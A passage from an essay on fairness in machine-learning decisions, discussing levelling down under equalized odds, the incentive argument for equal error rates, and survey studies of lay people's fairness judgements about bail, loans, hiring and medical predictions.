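In the bank example, repayers in A lost loans without any benefit to B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, after an old objection to equality in philosophy. Their example is software that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients until further changes would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital could close it by missing more cancers in white patients. The miss rates would then be equal, but some white patients would die and no Black patient would be better off.

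This happens because most methods are designed to equalize error rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. Changing the decisions about which the model is least certain reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the methods tend to improve the rate for one group and worsen it for the other. In the loan example, the bank could instead raise B's true-positive rate to A's 90% by lending to everyone in B with a high or middle score and half of those with a low score. It would then make 63 mistakes, compared with 55 when it lowers A's rate to 60%.

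Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard Fairlearn example on income data and found that it narrowed gaps by improving one group's results and worsening the other's. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which hides the harm to one of them. Constraints applied during training can have the same effect or a worse one. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a method that penalizes gaps raised the equalized-odds score on a set of celebrity photographs from 82 to 94, but accuracy for the worst-off group fell from 83.8% to 83.2%.

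Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers, and leave groups that already do better as they are. This gives up strict equality, and it doesn't settle what the minimum should be or how many false alarms are acceptable to reach it.

Weerts and colleagues point out that worse decisions for one group can sometimes benefit another. If a firm can interview only 20 people, rejecting a qualified man opens a place that may go to a qualified woman. Past injustice might justify that transfer. Missing a white patient's cancer does not create treatment for anyone else, so the same defence doesn't apply.

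### Who pays for poor predictions

The main defence of forcing error rates to be equal is that it gives decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions. Otherwise, a bank may decide that studying a small group isn't worth the cost, and the group's qualified members go without loans. Under equalized odds, the group the bank predicts worst limits its results. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, which can reduce that uncertainty.

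The loan example supports this. Suppose the bank could collect data that made its scores as accurate for B as for A. Without a constraint, this would reduce its mistakes from 50 to 40. Under equalized odds, it would reduce them from 60 to 40, so the better data would be worth twice as much to the bank. Repayers in B would also have a 90% chance of a loan instead of 60%.

But until the bank improves its data, the 15 additional repayers in A who go without loans are harmed too, and they can't collect better data about B. In a court, the harm falls on the people it jails and on the victims of crime, and a judge doesn't lose money when predictions are poor. Better data may also be unavailable, or may not close the gap if the groups differ in how many of their members are high-risk.

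Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when a decision-maker can no longer invest in better data. Following that advice protects individuals from unnecessary lotteries and refusals, but it is in tension with the incentive argument, which requires the constraint to be in force while improvement is still possible. A regulator could reconcile the two by announcing the requirement in advance and giving firms time to collect data before it took effect. None of these experiments tested whether firms would respond by collecting better data, because they all used fixed sets of past records.

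## Surveys of what people judge fair

Many arguments about equal error rates ultimately rely on intuitions, such as that juries of six and twelve treat innocent defendants unequally. Since 2018, several research teams have asked people outside the debate which criteria they find fair, mostly by paying workers on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The results conflict, largely because the studies offered people different choices.

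### Choices about detention

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause expected most people to judge a crime-prediction tool by its error rates, as ProPublica had. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 screens. Each screen showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten people, and the predictions two equally accurate algorithms made for them. The worker chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory, and a program worked out which fairness criterion best fitted the worker's choices. A second run, with 50 people per scenario, used a different list of criteria.

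| Criterion that fitted the person's choices | Crime, first run | Cancer, first run | Crime, second run | Cancer, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Equal false-positive rates | Not on the list | Not on the list | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false-negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
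| None clearly | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that demographic parity best captures how people think about fairness. But they never compared it with equal false-positive rates, the criterion that matters most to defendants who would not reoffend, because neither run included both criteria.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) did make that comparison in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers about models for granting bail, where a false positive is a defendant who is denied bail but would have turned up for trial. Each worker compared two models shown in bar charts. The first model equalized one property between Black and white defendants but not another, and the second did the reverse.

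Between 54% and 57% of respondents preferred equal false-positive rates to equal accuracy, while 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy. Respondents also compared equal false-positive rates with granting bail to the same share of each group. If white defendants did worse under the unequal model, 47% preferred equal false-positive rates and 16% preferred equal shares. If Black defendants did worse, respondents had no significant preference.

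Harrison and colleagues describe the choice between equal false-positive rates and equal accuracy as the COMPAS dispute. They say a model can't achieve both, but the original classifier in the hiring example does. They didn't offer participants predictive parity, the criterion at issue in the COMPAS dispute, as a choice. Their result suggests that people care about mistaken denials of bail, but not that they would side with ProPublica against Northpointe.

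Neither team told people that the outcome was a person's own doing. Srivastava and colleagues mentioned that people from high-crime neighbourhoods are more likely to reoffend, which if anything suggests that circumstances are responsible. Still, most people probably hold offenders responsible for their crimes and don't hold patients responsible for skin cancer. If ideas about what people deserve had guided the answers, the two scenarios should have produced different results, yet demographic parity was the best fit in both. Many workers may have looked only at the predictions and ignored the true outcomes. One complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", an objection someone could make even if the predictions were correct.

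Harrison and colleagues also asked whether people would rather have a human judge than either model. In the comparison of false-positive rates with accuracy, 66% to 81% preferred the judge. Across the whole study, the most common reason people gave was that a judge can consider each case individually, which no group criterion guarantees.

### Loans, jobs and merit

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018), Mechanical Turk workers judged how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

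In two experiments, with 200 and 1,800 people, people rated no other division significantly fairer than the proportional one at any pair of rates. People in the second experiment also learned the applicants' race. When the rates were far apart, they rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than an equal split, but only if the better applicant was Black.

This supports rewarding merit, if a repayment rate counts as merit. The workers weren't told why the rates differed, so a low rate could have reflected carelessness or a lost job. The result is close to Broome's view that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It is not evidence for or against equal error rates, because the scenario has only two applicants and doesn't specify whether either repays. Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it is different from calibration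 within groups, because a bank with perfectly calibrated scores could still give the weaker applicant nothing.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total. One was about an algorithm that recommends applicants for job interviews, and the other was about an algorithm that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated everyone alike regardless of group. Others read that it favoured people from historically marginalised groups, or people from historically privileged ones, over others with similar qualifications or criminal records.

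People of all political views and backgrounds approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail, participants from racial minorities and those from the majority split the same way. Telling participants that hiring or bail had long been unjust did not change their views.

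This partly agrees with the loan study, since in both, people wanted decisions to follow the facts about each person, and race still affected some of their judgements. But the popular option is closer to a single standard for people who look alike on paper than to equal error rates. The same description would be true of the court in the infra-marginality example, even though its false-positive rates are unequal. People are also more plausibly responsible for their qualifications than for their risk scores, but Lima and colleagues didn't say how the applicants had acquired their qualifications.

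### Claims based on need

The clearest support for equalized odds comes from a very small study. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had casework experience. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and used artificial records modelled on those of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores calls to a child-abuse hotline. Eight of the twelve participants said that a fair algorithm should have equal error rates across groups for every characteristic they considered, from the child's age to the family's race. Of the answers, 43% supported equal shares of high-risk predictions, and 42% supported leaving the characteristic out of the model.

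Most of the supporters wanted predictions to be accurate for everyone. Several objected to making predictions worse for one group to match another, although at least one parent accepted this. Their support is therefore compatible with Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down.

Children and parents both have claims here. A false negative leaves a child in danger, and a false positive can lead to an investigation of parents who have done nothing wrong. Children are not responsible for being at risk, so their claim rests on need. The parents' claim is closer to an innocent defendant's. Cheng and colleagues asked about both error rates together, so their results don't show which claim mattered more to respondents.

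Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested whether people want equality in whichever mistake they consider more harmful. They surveyed 213 people about three imaginary systems, which assigned intensive-care beds, controlled access to medical devices by face recognition, and blocked fraudulent rent payments. On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated the harm to a patient of wrongly missing intensive care at 1.89 and of receiving it unnecessarily at 1.06. But the overall correlations between ratings of harm and preferred fairness criterion were all weak, and none was significant. Judging from the reported p-values, some of these correlations rest on only about 60 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

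The same study makes a rare comparison between an intensive-care bed, which is mainly a benefit, and a blocked payment, which is a burden. Preferences did not differ significantly between the two systems for the whole sample, but they did among white participants, who leaned towards equal false discovery rates for hospital beds and equal shares of positive decisions for fraud. Haider and colleagues measured mistakes only among people with the same prediction, so their results can't show how much support equalized odds would have had.

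The most recent survey, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. In it, 85 people rated software for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on group A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on group B was 78% accurate. People then rated three combined systems, with accuracies of 88% for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B. People preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, but otherwise gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap.

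Tong and colleagues conclude that requiring equal error rates can conflict with what people consider fair. But they asked about accuracy, and part of the result is hard to interpret as a judgement about fairness. People tended to rate the unequal system above the one with 88% accuracy for both groups, although the equal system is better for B and no worse for A. This preference was weaker than the preference over 83% for both. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a baseline. Some may also have rated how believable each system was.

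When the group with better predictions also had more training data, people no longer rated the unequal system significantly higher than the others. They may be less willing to accept a gap that better data could close.

### Wording, displays and samples

Harrison and colleagues asked separately whether a model was biased and whether it was fair. Of their respondents, 39% rated at least one model as no more than somewhat biased and also no more than somewhat fair, in some cases because its error rates were equal but high. Srivastava and colleagues asked only which algorithm was more discriminatory, so their respondents might have answered a question about fairness differently. The eight people who said yes in Cheng and colleagues' interviews were not all agreeing to the same claim, because interviewees understood the question in three ways: whether equal error rates are enough for fairness,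 whether fairness requires them, and whether someone should enforce them.

Tong and colleagues' wording is also ambiguous. A system that "accurately identifies cancer" 78% of the time could be right about 78% of all patients or find 78% of the cancers. Anyone who read it the second way was comparing true-positive rates.

The way the two detention studies displayed their data may explain part of the conflict between them. Respondents can check demographic parity by counting predictions, but to compare false-positive rates, they must first set aside everyone who has the outcome. Srivastava and colleagues mostly left this work to respondents, while Harrison and colleagues charted the calculated rates. When Srivastava and colleagues showed the calculated figures to 20 people per scenario, demographic parity still matched the answers of 17 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the cancer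 scenario.

Error rates are easy to misread even when they have already been calculated. One of Harrison's respondents objected to "mistakenly denying bail to 35% of Whites and African Americans", but the 35% referred only to defendants who would have turned up for trial. Haider and colleagues report that 90% of their participants correctly answered at least two of four questions about the charts, which is a lenient standard. They also describe *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) as finding that people understand written rules such as demographic parity well, but demographic parity is the criterion that requires no conditional rates.

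None of the samples represents the public. Srivastava's workers were 74% liberal, and Tong and colleagues recruited mainly people with technical backgrounds and kept only 85 of the 380 who began. Two of Cheng's four parents had only adult children. The choice of respondents matters, as Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience influence which facts about a defendant they think a bail algorithm may fairly use. Harrison and colleagues suggest repeating their study with people who have been through the criminal courts.

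### What agreement can settle

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the right criterion for a given setting is the one that matches people's idea of fairness there. If so, a good enough survey could identify the right criterion, but a majority could never be wrong about fairness, even when it favoured itself.

Rawls defended a more modest view, which treats considered judgements as evidence. People make these judgements calmly, knowing the relevant facts and having no stake in the answer. A theorist revises principles to fit them, and sometimes revises the judgements to fit a convincing principle. On this view, Di Bello and O'Neil's principle of equal protection would gain support if most informed people thought innocent defendants should run equal risks of conviction.

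Few survey answers meet this standard. Harrison's respondents took a median of 14 minutes, and one, a white American, chose a model because it worked better for white Americans. Cheng's long interviews come closer, but there were only twelve. Surveying many people adds little if they all make the same mistake, such as misreading a chart.

Other philosophers, including Peter Singer, doubt that even considered moral intuitions deserve much weight. Shared upbringing, self-interest or evolution could lead people to agree on a judgement whether or not it is true. Saxena and colleagues note that people approve of self-driving cars that minimise total deaths but don't want to buy one. Doubts about intuitions apply equally to philosophers' verdicts on misgraded papers and biased coins. They are a good reason to ask where a judgement comes from, but rejecting all such judgements would leave little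 to support any criterion, including a single threshold based on costs and benefits.

Surveys are better evidence of whether people would accept a policy. A county may have good reason to consult its residents before using a risk score, even if the majority could be mistaken about fairness. But in nine of the twelve comparisons by Harrison and colleagues, at least 24% of people preferred each side, so either choice would disappoint many. The researchers explicitly decline to say which side is right.

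None of these studies examined whether the people being compared were equally deserving. A survey could test whether people connect equal error rates with desert by showing everyone the same table of hiring errors but varying how the qualified applicants gained their skills, for example through years of evening study or through expensive schools. Higher support for equal error rates in the evening-study version would be evidence that people make this connection, though not that they are right to do so.
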